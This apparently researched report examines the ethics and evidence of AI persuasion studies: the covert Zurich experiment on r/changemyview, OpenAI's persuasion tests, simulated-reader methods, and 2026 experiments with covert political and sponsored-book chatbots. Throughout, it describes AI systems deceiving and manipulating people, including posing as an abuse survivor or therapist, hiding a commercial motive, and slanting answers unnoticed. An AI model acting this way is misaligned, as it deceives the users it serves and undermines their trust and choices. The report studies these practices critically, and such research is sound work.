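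Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided its review board did not need to assess the project because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes. After the outcry, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an editorial expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but said the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. It did not retract the paper.

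The Zurich researchers had a weaker defence than Facebook because they were breaking the terms of service and so could not appeal to them. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also consider the Zurich experiment worse because its manipulation was more personal and more political. The legal gap that Facebook benefited from remains. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research believes companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than scientists face. It wants regulators to make companies disclose experiments on the public, and cites a Minnesota law on social media manipulation as a model.

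### Why people object to experiments

Some of the anger at Facebook may have been about experimentation itself. Facebook chooses every day which posts people see, and a permanent change to the news feed might have attracted less attention than a one-week test. Meyer, Heck and colleagues examined this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it either on their badges or on a poster. People tended to rate a random comparison of the two as less appropriate than imposing either one on everybody.

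Aversion to an experiment is hard to justify if both options are acceptable and nobody knows which works better, since the experiment exposes people to nothing worse and may help future patients. However, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than the worst policy being tested. This result may differ from findings of aversion because of the scenarios or how the researchers compared ratings, so the aversion probably exists in some settings but not all.

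If the aversion to experiments exists, it weakens one possible complaint against covert field experiments, that random assignment is wrong in itself. It does not excuse treatments that would be wrong to give everyone. Few people would accept an AI that might pose as a rape survivor answering every post on r/changemyview, so the Zurich experiment did not compare two unobjectionable options.

People also object specifically to secrecy. In *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, Desposato (2018) randomly varied the descriptions of two hypothetical studies and found that both scholars and members of the public reacted badly to deception and to the absence of consent. In some cases, half the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

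Researchers can use such surveys before a study begins. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes telling people similar to the intended participants everything about the study, including the deception, and asking whether they would take part. If more than about 5% would refuse, the researchers should reconsider. Many of the field experiments in Desposato's survey would fail by that standard. However, the 5% threshold is only a suggestion, and people may refuse a hypothetical study more readily than they would resent a real one that did them no harm.

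### Permission from the community

Individual consent cannot fully address harm to a forum, which is one reason to ask its moderators as well. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that researchers working in a community need the consent of its authority. The rule was originally for rural communities, but Hurst also applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration before they start. On this view, Reddit moderators have a similar role because they have taken on a duty to protect the forum and enforce its rules.

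Some communities already require researchers to ask permission. Anyone who wants to do research on the forum r/schizophrenia needs its moderators' approval, but a British team collected and analysed members' posts without asking. The team retracted its paper after complaints, Retraction Watch reports. The moderators then polled users, who chose to keep the approval rule. The study only observed users, so the case for asking permission is even stronger when researchers intend to intervene.

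A commenter on that article reasonably objected that a group would have to establish its right to make such decisions for the people being studied. Users do not usually elect moderators, and moderators might approve a study that many members would refuse, or block one that might embarrass them. A forum that organizes harassment should not be able to veto all research into harassment. Moderators' permission is therefore best treated as an extra safeguard for experiments that disrupt a community, not a substitute for individual consent or a condition of every study.

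Research can still be possible when it requires permission. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's examples of good practice include *CivilServant*, a project on community-led experiments in platform governance, and the r/AskHistorians forum's policy for researchers. In studies of covert persuasion, moderators could agree in confidence without telling ordinary users. That would solve the problem of permission but might damage trust more, since users would later learn that their own moderators had helped deceive them.

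### Applying Hurst's tests to the Zurich experiment

Hurst told Horizons that a study without prior consent needs community permission and must meet four other conditions: the risk is low, no other method is available, the potential knowledge is enough to justify waiving consent, and researchers promptly debrief participants and let them opt out of having their data used.

Hurst defines low risk much as the Common Rule does, as the sort of risk people face in daily life. Most of the Zurich comments probably met this standard, because people who post on r/changemyview expect strangers to contradict them. The comments from an invented trauma counsellor and abuse survivor probably did not, because forum users often read accounts of traumatic events but do not ordinarily discover later that researchers had a machine invent one to influence them. Profiling people from their posting history added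 a privacy risk that the generic replies did not carry.

Whether there was an alternative method depends on the research question. Studies with consent can compare AI and human arguments, but they are much less suited to measuring persuasion among people who suspect nothing, so the secrecy has some justification on this test. The false identities have almost no justification, because the generic condition showed that the AI could take part in discussions without information about the poster, and the researchers could have instructed it never to claim personal experience and still made the main comparison.

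The study was designed without a control group, so it fails the test of value even if its question passes. Reviewers could have noticed the omission before the experiment began.

The debriefing also fell short because the researchers offered it only after preparing draft results, so users had no chance to keep their data out of the first analysis. A public announcement can miss people who have stopped visiting the forum. The team knew every original poster's username and could have sent each a private message with an explanation and a way to opt out.

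On community permission the verdict is simple. The researchers did not ask, and the moderators would have refused.

Hurst would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing with an opt-out, but said she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. Older rules did not anticipate this difficulty. In a conventional experiment, reviewers can read the script before anyone hears it, but a language model writes a new message for each person. A committee can instead review the model's instructions, prohibit certain claims, and require a person to check every message before it goes out, which the Zurich plan did not.

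### Studies with a hidden purpose that pass

Researchers have more freedom once people know they are in a study. A US government advisory committee worked through examples of the exemption for harmless behavioural studies (HHS, 2017). Its advice is not binding, but it shows which studies reviewers are likely to exempt.

| Study | What participants know | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant customers receive one of two tipping policies and complete a survey | They agree to a survey and know that some aspects will stay hidden until the end | Yes | The difference is brief and harmless |
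| A fake dating app shows students that a prospective date has rejected them | They agree to take part and know that researchers are withholding some aims and methods | No | Many would feel humiliated |
| Nursing home patients hear music every night for two weeks | They know about the music and agree to it | No | The intervention is harmless but not brief |
| Researchers alter a pedestrian signal and film people crossing | Nothing | No | Nobody has agreed in advance |

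The restaurant study resembles an ordinary AI persuasion experiment. Researchers could invite adults to discuss a public issue with a chatbot, tell them that some details will be hidden until the end, and then reveal that the chatbot had been arguing for a chosen side. Such a study could qualify if the conversation is short and the subject is unlikely to distress anyone. It could also ask participants how much of a small bonus they want to donate and need not lose its eligibility, since the Common Rule includes dividing a nominal sum among its examples.

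The dating app shows that agreeing to be deceived does not make every deception acceptable. A chatbot that pretends to befriend lonely participants before exploiting their trust would probably fail for the same reason. The music study is a problem for research on gradual persuasion, because the committee interprets "brief" as no more than a few hours on a single day. An eight-week chatbot experiment would exceed that limit even if its messages were harmless. It could still be allowed, but a review board would have to assess it and decide how much the consent form could leave out.

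Researchers who study misinformation often use a milder cover story. Psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose work Swissinfo describes, give the example of telling participants that a study is about news consumption in general when it is really about fake news. They argue that researchers should still tell people from the outset that they are taking part in research, get explicit consent to use their data, and take steps to prevent harm. More elaborate deceptions need more justification. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, guidance from BYU's review board, classifies presenting a research team member as a fellow participant as deception. An AI that poses as another volunteer is a close equivalent.

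A version of the Zurich experiment could probably meet these standards. With the moderators' approval, researchers could invite users to join a study lasting several months, warn them that it would involve some deception, and reply only to posts by those who agreed. They could leave a random share of those posts without an AI reply, forbid the AI from inventing a personal history, and message every participant afterwards. Other readers would still see the comments, so the moderators would have to suspend the forum's ban on undisclosed AI and announce the suspension. The announcement would make people more suspicious, but they might stop thinking about it over several months, and researchers could measure whether the AI's persuasive effect grew as that happened.

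## Archived discussions and simulated readers as substitutes

The moderators of r/changemyview cited OpenAI's test on a downloaded copy of the forum as an alternative to the Zurich experiment. The test involves no deception and avoids several of the experiment's statistical problems. However, it measures how persuasive a reply looks to an outsider, which may differ from whether the reply changes the mind of the person it addresses. Other researchers have replaced the human reader with a language model.

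### How OpenAI's test works

The *o1 system card* (September 2024), one of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major models, describes a test of how persuasively the company's models write. OpenAI collected old posts from r/changemyview and persuasive replies that people had written to them, then prompted its models to reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. One example post argued that house guests should take their shoes off by default.

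OpenAI collected 3,000 of these grades, calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one, and called the result a percentile. GPT-4o scored 78.1, so its reply would get a higher grade than a human's about 78 times in 100. The score does not measure how much higher, because a 4 against a 3 counts the same as a 4 against a 1.

OpenAI repeated the test for the December 2024 edition of its *o1 system card* and again in early 2025 for its *o3-mini system card*. An Ars Technica article, *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, gives some of the later scores more precisely.

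| Model | Percentile in September 2024 | Percentile in later tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | 38 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | about 80 to 90 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | about 80 to 90 |
| o1 | not tested | high 80s |
| o3-mini | not tested | about 80 to 90 |

OpenAI attributes the differences between its two o1 reports to a newer version of GPT-4o and a later version of o1-preview. These updates cannot explain why GPT-3.5, a much older model, fell by 12 points. OpenAI probably also changed the raters, the posts or the human replies, so a model's percentile depends partly on the details of each test.

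Based on these and other tests, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of o1 and o3-mini as "Medium". It considered them about as persuasive as people but no better than top human writers, and it would have treated a score well above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. A five-step scale may make that score impossible to reach. For example, if a model always gets a 5, 20% of the human replies also get a 5, and ties count as half a win, the model reaches only the 90th percentile. OpenAI does not explain how it counted ties.

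### What the raters are judging

Posters on r/changemyview hold the view in question, and when they award a delta they have to admit they were at least partly wrong. OpenAI's raters grade replies without having to change their minds or admit a mistake. Someone grading a reply to the post about shoes may already wear shoes indoors, or may never have thought about it.

The grade could mean that the rater agrees with the reply, thinks it well argued, or expects it to convince somebody else. Such expectations are unreliable because people tend to think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. This would not matter if raters overestimated human and AI replies equally, but it would if raters, unlike original posters, gave extra credit for the fluent, orderly prose that language models produce.

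The test also leaves out conversation, in which a poster can raise an objection and wait for an answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found conversations more persuasive than single messages. Raters also have to read every reply, whereas a poster who gets ninety comments can skip most of them.

OpenAI's test avoids some of the biases in the Zurich comparison, because AI replies get no advantage from arriving early and posters can't delete the discussion. It is a reasonable way to compare the quality of written arguments. The system cards don't include a check of whether the grades predict real changes of view, although OpenAI could have done one using the forum's archive, which records which human replies won deltas. If raters gave those replies higher grades than unsuccessful ones, their grades for AI replies would be more credible.

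OpenAI also ran a second test, in which people read two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. In September 2024, the leading models ranked in the same order on both tests, which OpenAI took as a sign that its results were robust. But in both tests onlookers give their opinion of a text, so the agreement shows only that onlookers are fairly consistent.

### Comparing OpenAI's percentile with Zurich's

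GPT-4o's 78th percentile can't be compared directly with the higher percentiles from the Zurich experiment, because they measure different things. In that experiment, generic replies reached the 98th percentile among all users and personalized replies the 99th.

| | OpenAI's test | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Raters with no stake in the view | The person who posted the view |
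| What counts as success | A higher grade than a human reply | A delta |
| How the AI replies were produced | Each model replied to a prompt | A language model chose the best of 16 drafts |
| False identities | None described | Common |
| What the percentile ranks | Individual replies | Users' delta rates |

The last row makes the biggest difference. *Can AI Change Your View?* ranks the AI's delta rate among those of individual users. Most users have very low rates, so an AI can outrank nearly all of them even though more than 80% of its comments earn no delta.

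OpenAI's formula can be applied to the Zurich results by treating a delta as the higher grade and counting ties as half a win. A generic AI reply earned a delta 16.8% of the time and a human one 2.7% of the time, so most random pairings are ties. The probability that the AI reply comes out ahead is 50% plus half the difference between the rates, or about 57%. The same replies are therefore at the 98th percentile by one method and the 57th by the other. The 57th is so low mainly because deltas are rare, and it is no better a measure of persuasion than the 98th.

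Even with a common formula, the Zurich and OpenAI results would not be directly comparable. Choosing among 16 drafts and inventing a relevant life history could both have raised the Zurich rates. Those rates also do not measure GPT-4o alone, since other companies' models wrote some of the drafts. OpenAI's human baseline was probably harder to beat, since it used replies described as persuasive, while the Zurich baseline included every direct reply. The Ars Technica headline overstates OpenAI's result, because OpenAI compared its models with a selection of replies, not with 82% of Reddit's users.

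### Persuasion in OpenAI's risk frameworks

OpenAI ran the test because persuasion was one of four risks that it tracked closely. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped it in April 2025. A risk now had to meet five criteria:

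- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure it;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the harm would not be possible with older tools;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It did not specify which ones persuasion failed, although its explanation emphasizes severity. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to address persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

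The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a topic for further research. He added that similar frameworks at other labs had never included persuasion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has since brought the subject back in a weaker form. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and includes election interference in the definition. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set capability levels for it, though it has for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better safeguard than testing beforehand.

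Neither framework commits OpenAI to repeating the r/changemyview test. There is a case for preferring monitoring, because the damage from an influence campaign depends on accounts, audiences and reach, which ratings can't measure. But monitoring can reveal that someone misused a model without showing whether anyone believed the result. Other developers still publish persuasion tests, such as the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, which measured changes in belief and behaviour directly.

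### Language models as the audience

OpenAI's system cards also include tests with no human audience. In a game called MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. When GPT-4o also played the con artist, it got a payment in 1.1% of conversations. According to OpenAI, o3-mini without its safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations, though it collected only 9% of the available money, or roughly $11 per payment. The test is cheap and harms nobody, but its results apply to real fraud only if GPT-4o responds to a con artist roughly as a person would.

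Chen, Chen and Li tested whether models respond as people do in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026). They used 3,016 pairs of replies from the r/changemyview archive. In each pair, one reply had directly won a delta, the forum's mark for a reply that changed someone's view, and another from the same discussion had not. Eight language models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

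The models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, since half the replies were successful. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

The models also differed widely in how often they simulated a poster being persuaded. The reported error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. When Chen, Chen and Li asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an observer instead of playing the poster, its rate fell to about 20%. A researcher using Gemini as a simulated audience could report that an argument persuades most people or hardly anyone, depending on the prompt. Using several models would not solve the problem, because their responses matched one another considerably more than they matched those of the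 human posters.

Longer replies and replies with links, the strongest cues, did better with both people and models. But replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to win deltas from people, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with the models. The odds ratios for new vocabulary were 1.15 for people and 0.91 for models, where a ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with success. Claims of expertise or personal experience also counted for more with the models than with people, and emotion counted for less. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones, although the human figure comes from only about 60 replies.

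This preference for credentials may help explain the Zurich experiment's invented identities, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the language model that picked the winning drafts overvalued personal experience as these models did, it would have favoured drafts that claimed such experience.

The low agreement doesn't prove that the models are bad judges of people. Chen, Chen and Li compared the models' judgments only with those of the posters, so human observers might have done no better. Some replies counted as failures may have succeeded after further discussion, and the models knew the posters only through their writing. But the archive has been public for years, and any model trained on these discussions would have had an advantage.

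### Tracing beliefs during a conversation

A better simulated reader would need to update its stated beliefs the way people do. To study how people's beliefs change, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (June 2026) had paid volunteers debate GPT-5 and rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* covers 255 of these conversations, on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". The volunteers gave informed consent and learned afterwards that their partner had been an AI.

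The researchers grouped 84 people by the pattern of their beliefs. In one group, 44 people moved by an average of only 4 points. In the other, 40 people moved by an average of 44 points, shifting sharply at first and then drifting part of the way back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group. However, the method always divides people into groups, and the researchers acknowledge that the division mostly reflects how far people moved overall.

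They then built a simulated reader around a small network of related beliefs. For example, a reader who believes that short videos damage attention is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims. A formula then strengthens or weakens the beliefs that each claim concerns, according to the claim's relevance and style, and a language model writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. In an ordinary simulated reader, a language model plays the part without a belief network.

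| Test | Belief network | Ordinary simulated reader | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, scored from 0 to 100 by a language model | 81.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Average error in predicting a person's beliefs (0–1 scale) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats the claim (0–1 scale) | −0.069 | +0.076 | not tested |

The human-likeness score is the main result, but it is weak evidence because the judge was a language model. The prediction test is more relevant because it compares each simulation with what real people went on to believe. In that test, the belief network was barely better than the ordinary simulated reader, and both did about as well as using one person's answers to predict another's. The test covered 76 people and one claim, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

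The clearest finding is that ordinary simulated readers failed when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. In that version of the test, repetition moved the ordinary reader more than GPT-5's arguments did. In an extreme case about internet censorship, the reader's belief rose from 3% to 92% after repetition but did not move when GPT-5 argued the point.

Such a reader can also reverse the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared five advanced models with the persuader that only repeats itself, which came second of six with the ordinary reader and last with the belief network. They did not test repetition on people, so they have no human ranking to compare, but few people would reverse their view of censorship because someone repeated a sentence four times. The same weakness could inflate scores in games such as MakeMePay. It would be more serious if a developer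 trained a model to persuade simulated readers, since the model might learn tricks that work only on them.

### What correlations in the archive can show

Researchers can also study the deltas that people have already awarded. These come from real readers who held a view and changed it without a researcher intervening, but it is hard to work out why.

*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* examines whether persuasion depends on a commenter's place in a discussion as well as on their argument. The data cover 283,751 comments by 34,907 challengers between 2013 and 2015. The researchers paired each commenter who won a delta with the non-winner whose vocabulary was most similar, then mapped who had replied to whom just before the delta. More central commenters were more likely to win a delta, and winning one made them even more central.

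Comparing two people who used similar words in the same discussion rules out differences in topic or poster as explanations for why only one succeeded. But a poster who is starting to waver may ask a commenter more questions, which puts that commenter at the centre of the discussion before the poster awards a delta. In that case, the growing persuasion causes the central position rather than resulting from it. Commenters who know the subject well might also attract more replies and make better arguments, even if their vocabulary matches a rival's.

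The later gain in centrality is easier to interpret because the researchers compared how each pair's positions changed from before the delta to after it. That comparison still assumes that the two commenters' positions would otherwise have changed in similar ways. But a conversation that was already going well might have kept growing without a delta.

Similar problems arise in identifying what makes a comment persuasive. Longer replies and replies with links earn more deltas, but people who look up sources may also know more, and adding links to a weak argument might not make it more persuasive. Researchers can adjust for length, timing and past success, but not for unrecorded traits such as knowledge or tact.

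These archives are least useful for comparing AI with people. Discussions from 2013 to 2015 predate modern chatbots, and more recent ones may contain unlabelled AI comments. Correlations in the archives can suggest which kinds of argument to test, but researchers would still need to randomly assign those arguments to people who hold the opposing view.

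## Hidden persuasion among people who agreed to take part

Researchers can hide persuasion from people who have agreed to be in a study and still assign it at random. Two experiments from 2026 did this, with very different results. In one, a chatbot that covertly argued about an economic policy for eight weeks barely changed opinions. In the other, a chatbot that covertly promoted certain e-books changed the choices of about a third of its users in a session of a few minutes.

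### What participants agree to

People who join a study can accept different amounts of concealment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues hid only whether a participant's conversation partner was a machine. They did not ask people to guess whether it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. In any study of hidden persuasion, asking participants what they suspect may make them suspicious, so researchers usually have to wait until the end to ask.

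Other researchers hide what the AI is trying to achieve. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions while talking to an AI agent. Some agents had instructions to influence them covertly. People who talked to those agents were more likely to shift towards harmful options than people who talked to a neutral agent. A study like this gives participants bad advice, so a good debriefing has to correct the advice as well as reveal the deception.

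For the e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited only Prolific workers who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. The participants also gave informed consent before they started. They knew that researchers might mislead them, but not how or about what. Princeton University's review board approved the study. In the instructions for the covert chatbots, the researchers truthfully told the language model that users had consented to being deceived and would be debriefed, whereas the similar assurance in the Zurich experiment was false.

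Recruiting people who accept deception in principle could bias the results in either direction, because they may be less bothered by manipulation than other people or more alert to it. Fewer than a quarter of the people whom a chatbot covertly persuaded reported noticing any bias, so most were apparently not very alert. But Salvi and colleagues had no comparison group of people who had not agreed to deception, so they could not measure how much agreeing to it affected the results.

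### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

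Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation was about 11 times as effective by the first measure and 21 times by the second. Rounding explains part of the gap between these ratios, since an effect reported as 1 point could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A yes-or-no question also counts only people who switch sides.

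Both results come from one experiment, and the gap between them is too large to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size and the researchers did not adjust for earlier opinions, the 95% confidence interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. The true covert effect could then be zero, and even the top of that range is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

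The study's abstract leaves out details that matter for interpreting this result, including how often the policy came up, how long people used the chatbot, and which policy and language model the researchers chose. It also does not describe what participants consented to or how the researchers debriefed them. Participants presumably knew the chatbot was part of a study, but it is unclear whether anyone had warned them about deception.

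What participants know about the chatbot affects the study's realism as well as its ethics. People who know that researchers supplied it may avoid discussing politics with it or keep using their usual assistant for anything personal. Either habit would reduce the effect of covert persuasion. But eight weeks is long enough for people to stop thinking about the study, which is unlikely in a ten-minute survey.

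### Too few conversations or too little persuasion in each

The effect may be small because the policy rarely came up, so few people received any covert arguments, or because it came up often but the arguments did little. Chen and colleagues, including Kalla, similarly distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it.

The reported effect is probably an intention-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. If the chatbot had no influence on those people, the average equals the share of users who raised the topic multiplied by the effect on them. Many combinations would produce 0.034:

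| Share of users who raised the policy | Effect on those users (standard deviations) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 25% | 0.136 | 38% |
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |

If one user in ten raised the policy, the covert chatbot persuaded those users almost as well as an open conversation would have. Covert persuasion could then become much more effective during an election campaign, when people ask about politics more often. If every user raised the policy, covert persuasion was very weak, and more questions would make little difference unless the effects added up.

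The researchers could distinguish these cases using the chat records. People with the unmodified chatbot would also have raised the policy sometimes, and the covert arguments could not have prompted anyone's first mention of it, because nobody received one before then. Comparing the first two groups, counting only people who raised the policy at least once, would therefore give a fair estimate of the arguments' effect on those who received them. Comparing people within the covert group by how often they raised the policy would not, because people who often discuss a policy probably hold firmer views on it.

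Few conversations are likely to be about a single economic policy, since it is a narrow subject and most people use chatbots for other things. A user could spend hours with the chatbot on recipes and emails without giving it a chance to persuade them about the policy.

Each conversation may also persuade less. A covert chatbot has to answer the user's actual question, which leaves less room for argument, and it may not follow its instructions consistently. While preparing *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on UK policy issues, researchers checked whether their model would refuse to persuade. In one reply, it declined to campaign for a particular tax policy and compared several approaches instead.

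*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence of how much weaker an understated chatbot might be. Conversations moved people towards the model's position by 3.5 percentage points overall, but the effect depended on explicitly telling the model to argue for a side. When the model only gave information, the researchers found no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had considered worth detecting. The covert chatbot in the eight-week study probably fell between these two.

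However, an informative tone does not always weaken persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) removed the instruction to persuade from a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories and let it offer only relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief still fell by 11.6 points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as when the chatbot was told to persuade. The difference may be that the facts about a conspiracy theory mostly point one way, so an informative answer is also persuasive. On a disputed economic policy, an informative answer would normally include arguments from both sides.

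Fading could also have reduced the measured effect of the covert arguments. Those from the second week had six weeks to wear off, whereas the open conversation came at the end. The abstract does not give the delay before the researchers measured the open conversation's effect, but if they measured it immediately, the comparison favours the open conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that about 40% of an immediate effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect, so fading alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

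### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. When the researchers assigned their third group to have such a conversation, it was persuasive, so their conclusion depends on how few people would choose to have one.

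The eight-week result is good evidence against the fear that an ordinary assistant could transform its users' politics by slipping arguments into everyday answers. It is weaker evidence about AI persuasion in general, because the experiment covered one policy, one chatbot and one way of arguing covertly.

The choice of policy affects how often the topic comes up and how easily opinions move. People may ask a chatbot about immigration, abortion or a candidate more often than about an economic policy, though they may also hold firmer views on them. They might ask more about an unfamiliar issue, such as a local ballot measure, and also be easier to persuade. A company could also slant answers on dozens of issues at once, and the experiment could not show whether small shifts on each would add up to a larger change in how someone votes.

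A chatbot that participants already knew and trusted might have had more influence. They had at most eight weeks to get to know this one, while many people have used the same commercial assistant for years and trust it with medical or financial questions. The abstract does not report whether participants' trust in the study's chatbot grew over time.

The covert method was also cautious, because the chatbot waited for the user to raise the policy. A real operator could have it introduce the subject, for example by mentioning taxes when someone asks for help with a household budget. This would probably reach more people but increase the risk of discovery. A chatbot could also slant its answers by leaving out one side's best evidence, which users may find harder to notice than an argument.

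The experiment could also overstate the effect of a real campaign. The chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, whereas a campaign tries to move everyone to the same side. If the public is evenly divided, a campaign can convert only half of it, so an effect of 1 point on those people would change overall support by about half a point. But a campaign could also mobilize people who already agreed with it, which was how chatbots gained most of their signatures in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

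An effect of 1 percentage point is far smaller than one of 21, but it is close to the effect of campaign advertisements on vote choice, which is 0.7 points according to research cited in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. The comparison with advertisements overstates the chatbot's relative persuasiveness, because votes are usually harder to change than opinions on a policy. Still, a company that controls a popular assistant could reach all its users at almost no extra cost, whereas a campaign pays for every advertisement.

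### Sponsored books in an online shop

Salvi and colleagues studied choices instead of opinions. They invited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They did not know that the software had randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to count as sponsored.

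Because the sponsored books were marked at random, on average they suited readers as well as the others did. Without any promotion, people should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A rate well above that must come from the promotion.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five language models and showed five books for each request. In the placement condition, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the active persuasion condition, it had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this. The labelled condition kept the strong persuasion, but people were warned beforehand and the books were marked "Sponsored". In the subtle condition, the chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing.

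| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot, active persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Chatbot, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

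Conversation alone made little difference. The chatbot that only placed sponsored books first did 4.4 percentage points better than the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ detectably.

The models relied more on treating books unequally than on lying. Three language models labelled the persuasive techniques in each book description, and two researchers checked a sample of the labels. In the active persuasion condition, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and caveats about the other books were far more common. Outright false claims were rare. Adding caveats to the alternatives was the tactic most closely associated with success, followed by describing the alternatives flatly and linking the sponsored book to the reader's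 stated tastes. These are only correlations. The persuading models chose their own tactics, and some readers may have both prompted more persuasion and been easier to persuade.

### Subtlety, labels and what people noticed

Instructing the chatbot to be subtle made it much less persuasive. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, so the gain over simple placement shrank from 34.4 percentage points to 13.8. This was partly because the subtle instructions required the model to keep its descriptions similar in length, which made it harder to neglect the alternatives. Personalization and caveats also became less common.

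The chatbot in the active persuasion condition also hid its purpose, so the additional loss in the subtle condition came from having to argue without arousing suspicion. This suggests that hiding a speaker's motive gives people less reason to resist, but having to avoid discovery makes the speaker hold back. The same restraint may have weakened the political chatbot. If it lost as large a share of its influence as the subtle bookseller did, about 60%, the effect on each user who raised the policy would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations. A quarter of users raising the policy would then be enough to produce the observed average. This is only an illustration, but few conversations about the policy and weak persuasion within them could both have contributed to the small average effect.

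Labels had a smaller effect, reducing the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that labels help but can't rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers recruited the labelled and subtle groups in February 2026, about two weeks after the other three groups. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two rounds, so other differences between the rounds could affect comparisons across them, although both drew participants from the same website under the same rules.

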